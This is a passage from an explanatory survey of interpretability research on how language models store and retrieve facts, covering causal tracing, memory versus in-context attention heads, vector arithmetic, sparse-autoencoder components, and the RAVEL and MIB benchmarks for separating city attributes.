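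Weaker noise keeps the embeddings closer to real ones, but the model then often answers correctly anyway. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise to one standard deviation, the total effect became too small for them to trace anything. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noise even slightly weaker than the original can let the model recover the right completion. Meng and colleagues also tried noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, and the effects were smaller but still large enough for causal tracing.

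Zhang and Nanda looked for signs that noise damages processing in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one in which John gives something to Mary. Some late attention heads copy the right name to the output, and on normal sentences they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the heads attended to the other name in the same way. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

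This could be a reasonable response to not knowing which name was repeated, so it isn't strong evidence of damage by itself. In a more convincing test, Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of the heads that normally control where the copying heads attend. This recovered the whole preference for the right name when they had used a real second prompt (1.04), but only about half of it when they had used noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disturbed something else that the copying heads depend on. Zhang and Nanda describe their evidence as tentative.

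### The Eiffel Tower with noise, and with the Colosseum

They also returned to factual recall in GPT-2 XL and compared the two ways of removing a subject. They either added noise to "The Eiffel Tower" or replaced it with another real subject, such as "The Colosseum". In both cases, they then restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time.

With noise, a clear peak appeared around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found. With real substitutes, the peak almost disappeared in both probability and logit difference. Across different numbers of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with real substitutes.

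Broken machinery is one possible explanation, but the two versions also remove different information. Noise hides both which landmark the prompt names and the fact that it names a landmark. Switching to the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous old building in a European city. MLP layers that supply this shared information would help restore the answer after noise, but not after a substitution. Some of the original peak may therefore reflect what the Eiffel Tower has in common with other landmarks, rather than the fact that it is in Paris.

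Noise doesn't always give the sharper result. When Zhang and Nanda tested addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping in different numbers produced a peak up to four times as strong as the one from noise. They don't claim that results from noise are illusory.

Two other choices made by Meng and colleagues also sharpened the picture. One was to measure probability. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at the subject's last token and divided them by the effects at the tokens in the middle of its name:

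| How the subject was removed | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Real substitute | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token has by far the largest effect when measured by probability. When the measure is logit difference, its lead is only small with real substitutes, and with noise its effect is smaller than that of the middle tokens.

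The other choice was to restore several MLP layers at once. If the layers contributed independently, the effect of restoring five together would equal the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda repeated the original set-up, using noise to corrupt the prompt and probability to measure the effect, and found that restoring layers together gave a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum. The layers may jointly do something that none can do alone, or restoring a whole block may keep noised information from re-entering between its layers. Restoring single MLP layers produced only a weak peak, so in either case the higher peak is an effect of restoring the whole block.

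These results weaken the case that particular MLP layers store facts. They have less bearing on the 8.7-point effect, which came from restoring one complete state rather than a block of MLP outputs. The middle-layer state at the end of a subject's name may well carry the information needed to produce the answer, even if no narrow band of MLPs added it.

### Recall or a guess from the name

All of these experiments assume that a correct answer means the model recalled a fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) questioned this assumption with the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model might answer "Sweden" because it has learned where the author was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. They examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. For 510 of them, the model probably relied on this kind of shortcut,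 and for 365 the subject was so obscure that the model had probably never memorised the fact.

To separate these cases, the team built a new dataset for each of three models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. It covers seven relations, including "is the capital of". They used three tests:

- Confidence. The team put each subject into several rewordings of the same question. An answer counted as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five of them, and as a guess if it appeared for only one.
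- Familiarity. They took a subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019 as a sign of whether the model had memorised facts about it, with a threshold of 1,000.
- Shortcuts. They checked whether the answer repeated part of the subject, whether the model associated a person's name with that place, and whether the wording alone suggested the answer. For the last check, they replaced "Tokyo is the capital city of" with "It is the capital city of" and looked for the same answer among the top ten.

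For the shortcut group, they used invented people, towns and companies, which the model can't have memorised anything about. They also included ordinary sentences from Wikipedia whose next word isn't a fact. They applied causal tracing to 1,000 prompts from each group, with the same noise settings as Meng and colleagues. The examples below are from GPT-2 XL.

| Group | Example | What causal tracing found |
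|---|---|---|
| Recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | A clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token |
| Shortcut | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | No decisive token |
| Guess | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (it was Berlin) | Late layers at the prompt's last token |
| Ordinary text | "Nara also enjoyed success in the" → "singles" | Late layers at the prompt's last token |

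Only the recall group clearly showed the pattern that Meng and colleagues had described, and the two Llama models led to the same conclusions. These results support Meng and colleagues' account of recall, but they also show that an average can easily mislead. When Saynova and colleagues mixed recall, shortcuts and guesses in roughly equal parts, the same peak appeared, even though about two thirds of the prompts came from groups that don't show it on their own. They suggest that recalled answers dominate the average because the model gives them higher probabilities.

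The groups also differed when the team blocked attention from the last token to the subject. The answer's probability fell by up to 80% for recall, about 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text, but it didn't fall for shortcuts. Answers guessed from a name should have become less likely, since the model has to read the name to guess from it, but the shortcut group also includes answers that come from the prompt's wording. For example, GPT-2 XL made the invented Balo Windhair a citizen of Canada, a country that the wording alone was enough to suggest. Noise in the subject's name should do little to such an answer, which leaves little for causal tracing to restore.

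The sorting is imperfect, especially for prompts about capitals. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects for which the filters found no shortcut, and 938 of these were about which country or region an invented town was the capital of. Saynova and colleagues suspect that the sound of a town's name hints at its country, which their check on personal names can't detect. They left these answers out of the shortcut group, but similar hints could affect prompts about real capitals in the recall group. And because they used noise throughout, we can't tell from their results whether the recall peak would still appear with a real substitute for the subject.

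### One expert or several

Many recent models are more complicated than GPT-2 XL. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Restoring the whole block's output can show that the block matters, but not which expert was responsible.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) adapted causal tracing to mixture-of-experts models in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. They kept the noise at its original strength but measured the logit difference between CounterFact's true and false objects instead of probability. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they compared the logits of "Virginia" and "Milan".

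The team kept a fact only if both objects were single tokens, the true object's logit exceeded the other's by at least 1, and noise lowered that difference by at least 0.5. They went through the dataset in random order until they had 256 facts for each model, which took 390 records for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral. They used half of the facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested those choices on the other half.

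To isolate an expert, they calculated how much it added to the block's output in each run and restored only the difference:

expert's contribution = block output − block output without that expert

patch = contribution in the original run − contribution in the noised run

They added this patch to the block's output at the last prompt token in the noised run, and left the router's choices unchanged.

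In Qwen3, restoring the whole block at layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90 on the test facts. Restoring only expert 69 raised it by 0.46, which was 0.40 more than other active experts in the layer. Patches taken from other facts had no benefit (−0.03), so the expert wasn't simply pushing the model towards factual answers in general. Most of the gain came from a higher logit for the true object, not a lower one for the false object.

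But expert 69 is only a small part of the explanation. Noise had lowered the logit difference by about 5.7, so restoring the whole block recovered about 16% of that drop, and restoring expert 69 recovered about 8%. Expert 69 was the most effective active expert in 53 of the 115 facts where the team could rank the active experts, and restoring it never made the true object the model's first choice.

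Mixtral gave a different result. Restoring the block at layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the expert chosen by the same procedure raised it by only 0.10, less than the other active expert did. The two experts the router had picked for the original prompt worked better together than other pairs, by an average of 0.30, so in this model the effect comes from the pair. Lu and colleagues can't say why the results differ, because the models also differ in their training, their tokenizers and the facts that passed the filters.

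The gain varied little for noise of two to four standard deviations. With layer 44 and expert 69 fixed, it was 0.41, 0.46 and 0.48 for noise of two, three and four standard deviations, but only 0.10 for one. A more serious limitation is that Lu and colleagues restored experts only at the last token of the prompt. They therefore didn't test whether particular experts contribute to factual recall at the end of the subject's name, where Meng and colleagues had located it.

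Their filters also can't separate recall from guessing. A confident correct guess passes all three, because the model ranks the true object higher until noise hides the name. Native language and citizenship, which a model can often guess from a person's name, account for 42 of Mixtral's 256 facts.

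## Warsaw or London: components that recall or copy a capital

A model can recall a fact or guess it from a name, but it can also copy the answer from the prompt. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) uses prompts in which recall and copying give different answers, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model answers "Warsaw" if it relies on its memory and "London" if it relies on the prompt.

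Which answer is better depends on the situation. A user may want to give the model newer information than it learned in training, but the false sentence could also come from a web page that someone planted to mislead it. Yu and colleagues wanted to know what determines which answer the model gives, and whether they could control this from inside the model.

They paired each of 248 countries and territories, plus six alternative names, with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts. They let the model write a full sentence and checked which of the two cities it contained. They tested the four sizes of GPT-2 and six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

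### Familiar and obscure places

Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection of 210 million documents. Yu and colleagues could therefore count how many documents mention each country and each capital, and sort the prompts into ten groups from rarest to most frequent.

The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often models recalled its real capital. Models were also less likely to repeat a false capital if it was a familiar city such as Beijing than if it was an obscure one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models recalled the real capital more often overall, and this tendency appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries. These are only correlations, since familiar places differ from obscure ones in more ways than how often they are mentioned.

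*Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated this part of the study on 31 models, including much newer ones. It confirmed that larger models tend to rely more on memory, although model families varied a lot. The effect of a country's frequency appeared in 17 of the 31 models and was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest. The effect may be absent in some models because newer ones have been trained on so much text that they recall even obscure capitals well. But the training data for most of these models is not public, so Fouilhé and colleagues estimated frequency from general web, Wikipedia and news text, and the estimates may be off.

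The wording of the question often mattered more than the country. In Qwen3-14B, changing the question to "Of course, the capital of Poland is" shifted the share of recalled answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, placing an irrelevant 128-token passage about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of copied answers from 29% to 93%. In some other models, the same passage lowered it.

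So a model sometimes answers from memory and sometimes from the prompt. What we learn about its components from one template may hold only for that template.

### Scoring each head on Warsaw against London

To find the parts responsible, Yu and colleagues compared two answers to a single prompt. Because each head adds its output to the residual stream, it makes its own direct contribution to the logit difference:

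head's score = (head's output) · (direction of "Warsaw" − direction of "London")

The head's output here is its output at the last token, and the two directions are the ones that give "Warsaw" and "London" their logits. A positive score means the head pushes the answer towards Warsaw, and a negative score towards London.

The method takes little compute, but it measures only what a head contributes directly. Suppose an early head brings "Poland" to the last token, and a later MLP turns it into "Warsaw". The head is essential, but its own output may not favour either city, in which case it scores close to zero.

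Yu and colleagues scored all 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B (24 layers of 16) on 200 prompts. The model had recalled the real capital in half of these prompts and copied the city in the prompt in the other half, and both halves covered the full range from rare to frequent. Individual heads' scores varied between batches of prompts, but some heads consistently favoured one answer. Yu and colleagues call those that favour the real capital "memory heads" and those that favour the city in the prompt "in-context heads".

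A high score only makes a head a candidate. To test the candidates, they multiplied each head's output by a number α and let the rest of the model run as usual:

- α = 1 leaves the head unchanged.
- α above 1 amplifies it.
- α = 0 removes it.
- α below 0 reverses it, so that a head that favoured Warsaw now counts against Warsaw.

They tried a range of values on the same 200 prompts and kept the memory head and the in-context head with the strongest effects. The memory head was head 7 in layer 15.

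### Reversing one head

With the head and α fixed, they ran all 62,992 prompts. Before the change, Pythia-1.4B copied the false capital 26% of the time and recalled the real one 43%. With the memory head reversed, it copied 86.2% of the time and recalled only 4%. The link with frequency also disappeared, so the model copied almost as readily for well-known countries as for obscure ones.

This is a large effect for one head out of 384, but reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it. If the head normally adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of Warsaw, removing it lowers the difference by 2. Multiplying the head's contribution by −0.7, the value Yu and colleagues give in their main text, turns the +2 into −1.4 and lowers the difference by 3.4. The result therefore shows that this head can control the answer, but not that the model normally depends on it as much.

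The model's phrasing also changed. After the intervention, the number of answers beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 gave the false capital. These false answers make up nearly all of the copied ones. Reversing the head may have made the model repeat the whole sentence from the prompt, including "London". Yu and colleagues suggest something similar but didn't test it.

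Before the change, about 31% of answers contained neither city, and most of these repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". Part of the increase in copying came from prompts like these, where the model hadn't recalled the capital even before the change.

Making the model recall more was harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of recalled answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough if MLP layers store much of the knowledge. Amplifying the in-context head increased copying by only about 12 percentage points and had little effect when the false capital was a well-known city.

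### A memory head for geography

Yu and colleagues looked in the memory head's weights for signs that it retrieves facts in general, or even favours the truth, as its name suggests. They broke the weights down into the main directions in which the head can write, and listed the words closest to each. One direction was closest to "Italy", "Giovanni", "pasta" and "Naples", and another to "Greece" and "Athens". Many of the others were closest only to letter fragments, but the geographical theme was clear. The in-context head they examined showed no comparable pattern.

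They then tried the same intervention, with the same heads and values of α, on CounterFact prompts about many subjects. One prompt contains the claim that Google developed the Apple A5 chip, followed by a question about who created it. The intervention no longer worked. Recalled and copied answers both became less common, and the model more often gave an answer that was neither. The memory head therefore seems to handle recall of facts about places rather than recall in general.

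With a different sample of prompts, Yu and colleagues found another head, in layer 11, that gave similar results when they rescaled it, but its weights had no obvious theme. If they had found only that head, they would have had much less reason to connect the effect with geography.

Later work raises more doubts about whether heads have fixed roles. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that memory heads and context heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions isn't the sum of their separate effects. Its method discards heads that behave inconsistently, then rescales several of the remaining ones together.

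We also can't tell from the Warsaw and London prompts whether an in-context head uses the claim that London is Poland's capital or would promote any city mentioned earlier. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) separates these possibilities by asking about an unrelated country. After a false statement that Moscow is the capital of Germany, the model has to name the capital of Nigeria. The statement doesn't conflict with the right answer, but the study still identified a set of heads that respond to the earlier city. So when a model appears to accept a false claim, it may sometimes just be reusing words from the prompt.

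### A vector that turns Poland into Warsaw

A head that favours Warsaw over London doesn't explain how the model gets from a country to its capital. Merullo and Pavlick had examined this step with Carsten Eickhoff in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. To test whether the MLP that turns a country's name into its capital performs the same operation for every country, they took its output from one prompt and used it in another. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers numbered from 0 to 23, the procedure was as follows:

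1. Ask for the capital of Poland, after one solved example about another country. Convert the state at the last token into word probabilities after every layer. The most likely word is "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19.
2. Save the vector that the MLP in layer 19 adds to the state. Call it o_city.
3. Write a meaningless prompt that makes the model predict a country, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free".
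4. Run this prompt, but replace the outputs of the last few MLPs (layers 18 to 23) with o_city.

In the third step, the model would normally continue with "China". With o_city added, the most likely word became "Beijing". In simplified form:

state for Poland + o_city ≈ state for Warsaw

state for China + o_city ≈ state for Beijing

This resembles a well-known property of word2vec, an older method that represents each word by a fixed vector, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The prompt about China contains no hint that anyone wants a capital, so the instruction must come from the added vector. That vector came from a question about Poland, so it would have produced "Warsaw" if it had simply contained that question's answer.

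Across all the countries, the vector raised the right capital from about 10th place to about 3rd on average and made it the most likely word in 21.3% of cases. For American states, it raised the capital from about 17th place to 4th. In about 37% of the country cases, the vector had no real effect, and the model usually still predicted the country. Sometimes the model produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The team suspects that GPT-2 Medium hasn't learned many of the less familiar capitals, in which case no vector could bring them out.

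The vector was more useful when the prompt did ask for a capital. Given a plain question with no solved example, GPT-2 Medium named the capital immediately only 5.6% of the time, because it tended to start a full sentence instead. Replacing the late MLP outputs with o_city raised the rate to 33.0%.

Several limits affect how far we can generalise:

- Adding the vector at a single layer moved the capital up the ranking but not to the top. The model probably makes the change gradually, over several layers.
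- In GPT-J, a larger model, the same procedure had only a weak effect on capitals.
- The pattern of country first and answer second appeared for relations that pair each item with one other, such as a country and its capital. It didn't appear for a country and its official language, where several countries share an answer.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) offers another possible reason for the modest results. It argues that this kind of arithmetic works only in the part of a model's state that represents meaning. The state for a word also includes its spelling, capital letters and other properties unrelated to its meaning. Adding a vector to the whole state, as in the experiment with China, could therefore disturb the result with irrelevant differences between the words.

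The team also compared recall with copying by removing MLPs, starting from the last layer. In one test on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, the answer was a colour mentioned in the prompt. When the model could copy the word unchanged, removing 24 MLP layers lowered its accuracy by 17 points. When it had to change "brown" to "Brown", the same removal lowered its accuracy by 73 points, to 1%. Questions about capitals showed the same broad difference in all six models. Late MLPs seem to matter much more when the model has to produce a word that isn't in the prompt.

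### From Beijing to Abuja

If one vector can represent "capital of" for any country, the model should also have a representation of each country that works for any question about it. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of representation in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by asking it about the capital, currency and main language of ten countries.

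Deng and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. For each prompt, they kept the five most active features at every token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity rose and fell together across the prompt (a correlation above 0.9), and dropped any feature active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. This left about 70 linked groups per prompt, which they call components. Only two or three had a large effect on the answer when ablated.

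These few components usually corresponded to the country or the relation. The China component was identical for questions about the capital and the currency, and the language component was nearly identical for China and Nigeria. For later experiments, the team kept only the features that recurred across all the relevant prompts.

On a prompt about China's capital, Gemma gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the China component ablated, it still named capitals, but of other countries: Madrid came first with 39%, followed by Warsaw, Rome and Paris. With the capital component ablated, it no longer favored a capital. The word "the" came first with 12%, and "China" was slightly ahead of "Beijing".

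The separation was less clear for currencies. Without the currency component, the model still gave "Yuan" a probability of 59%. The rest of the prompt, which included three solved examples about currencies, may have been enough to show what kind of answer was needed.

Deng and colleagues then replaced components by ablating one and amplifying another. They used a differently worded question, to check that the components weren't tied to the prompts they came from. When the question was about the capital of China, the results were:

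| Components replaced | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China → Nigeria | Abuja | 87% |
| Capital → language | Mandarin (followed by Chinese, 27%) | 32% |
| Capital → currency | Yuan | 15% |
| China → Nigeria and capital → currency | Naira | 34% |
| China → Nigeria and capital → language | English | 71% |

Across all countries and questions, replacing the country gave the intended answer 96% of the time, replacing the relation 92%, and replacing both 90%. A larger version of the model, Gemma 2 9B, gave similar results (93%, 97% and 92%).

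"English" is the right answer for Nigeria, but it is weaker evidence because it is also one of the model's default answers. When the team ablated the Nigeria component on a prompt about Nigeria's language, "English" was still the top answer at 50%. "Abuja" and "Naira" are stronger evidence, because the model is unlikely to produce them unless it is representing Nigeria.

The team also chose the amplification strength for the components that gave the highest success rates, and doesn't describe checking that choice on separate prompts. This probably inflates the figures a little, but it can't explain much of the effect, because one setting had to work for all ten countries and another for all three relations.

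### How separate are country and relation?

These results suggest that the model doesn't store "the capital of China" as a single item. The same Nigeria component led to Abuja, the naira or English, depending on the question, and the same capital component worked with every country. If the model handled each combination as a unit, we wouldn't expect replacing half of it to give the right answer for the new combination.

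Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, while all three relation components appeared in layer 14 or later. This fits the order seen in GPT-2 Medium, where the country is present before the model turns it into a capital.

But the model could combine these separate representations in at least two ways, and Deng and colleagues' results are compatible with both. It might represent only "Nigeria" at first and look up the capital once it has processed the question. Or the Nigeria component might already bring in Abuja, the naira and English together, and the capital component might then select Abuja.

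Some combinations also failed even though their parts worked elsewhere. When the target was Russia's currency, replacing both components succeeded only 11% of the time in both the small and the large model. It succeeded every time for Russia's capital and language, and for the currencies of China, Britain and the United States. So the problem must lie in how the model combines Russia with currency, or in how it produces that particular answer, and testing the components separately wouldn't reveal it.

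The success with languages is compatible with the earlier finding that official languages don't follow the pattern of capitals, because the experiments test different things and use different models. Gemma can represent a question about languages in a separate component without adding the same fixed vector to every country to get its language.

### Two conflicting facts in memory

In the prompt about Poland, only one of the two answers comes from the model's memory. A model can also learn two conflicting answers when its training data contains contradictions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) uses patching to study this case. Its examples concern people's universities and employers rather than capitals, but finding a clean counterfactual is a problem there too.

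Pham and colleagues invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. For half of them, they added a second biography that contradicted the first on one fact. Niels Cavalli, for example, went to the University of Ukopnwm in one version and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The university names are random letters, so the models can't have learned them in earlier training. They then trained GPT-2 XL and three other models further on these texts and prompted them with the start of a biography, up to "University of".

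Ordinary patching required a prompt that leads clearly to "Ukopnwm", so the experiment used one about a person without a contradiction who had gone to the same university. But this prompt also differs in the person's name and everything else about them, which breaks the rule that only one thing should change.

They then changed the model instead of the prompt. For each model, they trained a twin on the same people but left out the contradictory biographies. They gave both models the same prompt about Niels Cavalli and copied the output of one attention layer, at the last token, from the twin into the original model. This technique, called cross-model activation patching, removes any mismatch between prompts. But the models' weights differ, so a copied value may not mean quite the same thing in both.

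The team selected cases where the conflicted model gave the contradictory answer and counted how often a patch switched it to the other one. They also tested this on DynamicQA, a dataset of real-world facts, again with altered versions added to the training text. With the best layer for each model and dataset, cross-model patching switched the answer this often:

| Model | Invented biographies | Real-world facts |
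|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% |

Ordinary patching did about as well as cross-model patching on the invented biographies, with 23.5% in GPT-2 XL and 62.6% to 72.6% in the other models. The simpler set-up of cross-model patching helps more with real facts, because the team couldn't easily find a second, uncontradicted subject with the same answer.

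All the best layers were near the end of the network, where the conflict also became visible. In GPT-2 XL, certainty about an answer rose at the same pace in the conflicted model and its twin until layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept rising in the twin but fell in the conflicted model. Pham and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises in the final layers, but it may only become visible there. They measured certainty by converting each layer's state directly into word probabilities, and earlier layers could hold both facts in a form that this method can't detect.

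Similarly, the success of late patches doesn't establish where the model stores the fact, because attention may by then be moving the university's name to the last token.

Patching selected heads worked better than patching whole attention layers. The team often found heads that specialised in one of the two competing facts in the invented biographies. Such heads were much rarer for real-world facts, which may help explain why patching worked less well on those facts. The team found no single circuit that settles conflicts in general, and suggests that separate circuits may encode the competing facts.

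## Paris and Tokyo: separating a city's country from its continent

When Deng and colleagues replaced China with Nigeria inside Gemma, the model usually switched to Nigeria's answer, whether they asked about the capital, the currency or the language. A model could store such facts separately or together in a way that can't be separated, and swapping the whole country doesn't show which. The *RAVEL* benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this by copying only part of one city's representation into a prompt about another.

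Suppose a model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". Researchers run it on "Tokyo is a large city", take the part of the model's internal state for Tokyo that they think represents its country, and write it over the same part of the internal state for Paris. If they chose the right part, the country answer becomes "Japan" while the continent answer stays "Europe". Copying the whole state would change both answers.

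If the swap works, the model has put information that leads to "Japan" into Tokyo's state, even though the sentence about Tokyo doesn't prompt for a country.

A person who believed that Paris was in Japan would also place it in Asia. If a model works out the continent from the country in the same way, no method can change the country without also changing the continent. A failed test may then be due to how the model works rather than a fault in the method. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible for some pairs of attributes.

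RAVEL includes prompts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The city prompts cover country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The team tested Llama-2-7B on 800 cities and 90 prompt templates, chosen so that the model was right 97.1% of the time before any patching.

### Scoring a partial swap

Two scores measure whether a swap changes what it should and nothing else:

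Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to the other city's value

Iso = share of prompts about the remaining attributes where the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes

Their average is the Disentangle score.

In an invented test, we copy a proposed "country" part from Tokyo to Paris, using ten prompts each for country, continent and language. The country answer becomes "Japan" on eight prompts, so Cause is 0.8. The continent stays "Europe" on nine prompts and the language stays "French" on five, so Iso is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. The Disentangle score is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. The 0.5 for language suggests that the copied part also affects which language the model gives.

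Only scores above 0.5 are evidence of separation. Copying nothing gives a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, which average 0.5. A perfect copy of the whole state also averages 0.5 if the cities have no attributes in common, because its Cause is 1 and its Iso is 0.

### Choosing the part to copy

In Llama-2-7B, the state at the last token of a city's name consists of 4,096 numbers. Papers on this benchmark call each number a neuron, although these aren't the MLP neurons described earlier.

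One way to choose among them is a trained mask, which gives each neuron its own switch:

new value = (1 − s) × Paris's value + s × Tokyo's value

s = σ(m/T)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts each neuron's m to make the patched model answer "Japan", with a penalty for copying many neurons. During training, the researchers gradually lower T, which pushes every s towards 0 or 1, so the final mask either copies a neuron or leaves it unchanged.

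The same method works with sparse-autoencoder features. Researchers encode the model's states for both cities as features, use the mask to mix the feature activations, and decode the result back into a model state.

A mask can only choose from the neurons or features it is given, and the country may not line up with any of them. Suppose a state has just two numbers, with Paris at (1, 2) and Tokyo at (8, 3), and later layers compute:

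country reading = 0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number

continent reading = −0.8 × first number + 0.6 × second number

Paris has a country reading of 2.2 and a continent reading of 0.4. Tokyo's readings are 7.2 and −4.6. Copying only Tokyo's first number into Paris's state gives (8, 2), with readings of 6.4 and −5.2, so both change. Copying only the second number also changes both. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to Paris's state instead gives (4, 6). This raises the country reading to 7.2, the same as Tokyo's, and leaves the continent reading at 0.4.

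Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions like (0.6, 0.8). It learns a set of them at right angles to one another, which together form a subspace, and copies only the part of the state that lies in that subspace:

patched state = Paris + WᵀW (Tokyo − Paris)

Each row of W is a direction of length 1, and multiplying a vector by WᵀW keeps only the part that lies in the subspace. Training starts with random directions. For each pair of prompts, it patches the state, measures the probability the model gives the expected answer, and adjusts the directions to raise that probability while keeping the model's weights fixed.

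This training rewards changing the country, but doesn't penalise changing anything else. Huang and colleagues therefore added a multi-task version, which also includes prompts about the other attributes and rewards the model for keeping those answers:

loss = −log P(Japan, when asked for the country) − average of log P(original answer, when asked for something else)

### Country, continent and language in Llama 2

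The team trained each method on half of the cities, used a quarter to tune it, and tested it on the remaining quarter. These are the results for changing the country:

| Part copied | Country changed (Cause) | Other answers kept (Iso) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 70.0% | 40.4% | 55% |
| Neurons, trained mask | 70.6% | 44.8% | 58% |
| Subspace, DAS | 83.8% | 30.1% | 57% |
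| Neurons, multi-task mask | 73.0% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Subspace, multi-task DAS | 65.6% | 82.7% | 74% |

Ordinary DAS was best at changing the country, but it left the other answers unchanged only 30% of the time. The multi-task version left them unchanged far more often, though it failed to change the country in about a third of cases. The autoencoder's score isn't directly comparable with the others, because the team chose its features with a linear classifier instead of a mask trained on patching.

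Some attributes were harder to separate than others. Country and language tended to change together, as did latitude and longitude, but the team could separate language from continent. The same pairs were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, which suggests that the model itself represents the paired attributes in overlapping ways.

The results also depended on the layer. In the first few layers, the subspaces that multi-task DAS found for the country didn't work on new cities. By layer 8 of 32, they changed the country fairly often, but Iso was only about 0.5. Iso rose to 0.8 by layer 16, where the overall score was highest.

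Deng and colleagues' experiments did not settle whether a model retrieves facts about a place before it has determined which fact the answer requires. Llama 2 seems to do so for at least some facts, because in its middle layers the hidden state for a city already represents the city's country partly separately from its continent.

### Autoencoder features and neurons

To compare autoencoder features with neurons fairly, researchers need to select both the same way. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used trained masks for both. They tested four public autoencoders on 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small knew. When they swapped the country at layer 1, DAS had a Disentangle score of 94%, the best autoencoder (OpenAI's) had 73%, and neurons had 71%. The other three autoencoders scored between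 43% and 59%. At layer 5, OpenAI's autoencoder scored 70% and neurons scored 73%.

Some autoencoders did badly partly because their reconstructions damaged the state before anything was swapped. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer-1 state with one autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model lost almost all its knowledge of the cities. OpenAI's autoencoder preserved about 95% of that knowledge, so reconstruction damage can't explain most of the performance gap between it and DAS.

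The neurons' 71% isn't impressive either, because it averages 96% success at changing the country with only 46% at preserving the continent. The 1,600 swaps appear to be every pairing of the 40 cities, including each city with itself. When both cities are on the same continent, the continent answer should stay right whatever the mask copies, so even the 46% probably overstates how well the neurons separated the two facts.

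These autoencoders and GPT-2 small are now old, but a larger comparison gave a similar result. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with one track for finding circuits and another for finding causal variables, meaning specific pieces of information that a model uses to reach an answer. The causal-variable track includes RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

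The track takes the causal abstraction test that Geiger and colleagues used on BERT and applies it to part of a state. For RAVEL, the hypothesis has one variable for each of the three attributes and a fourth that records which attribute the prompt asks about. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Half of the prompts ask about the swapped attribute, and the answers to the rest should stay the same, so a method that did nothing would still score about 50% or more.

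Mueller and colleagues tested Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B with existing autoencoders trained on general text. The scores below are from the best layer for each method:

| Part copied | Gemma: country | Gemma: continent | Gemma: language | Llama: country | Llama: continent | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace, DAS | 67% | 85% | 70% | 64% | 83% | 70% |
| Neurons, trained mask | 65% | 71% | 58% | 59% | 80% | 64% |
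| Autoencoder features, trained mask | 56% | 72% | 59% | 57% | 72% | 57% |
| Whole state | 57% | 62% | 56% | 53% | 62% | 57% |

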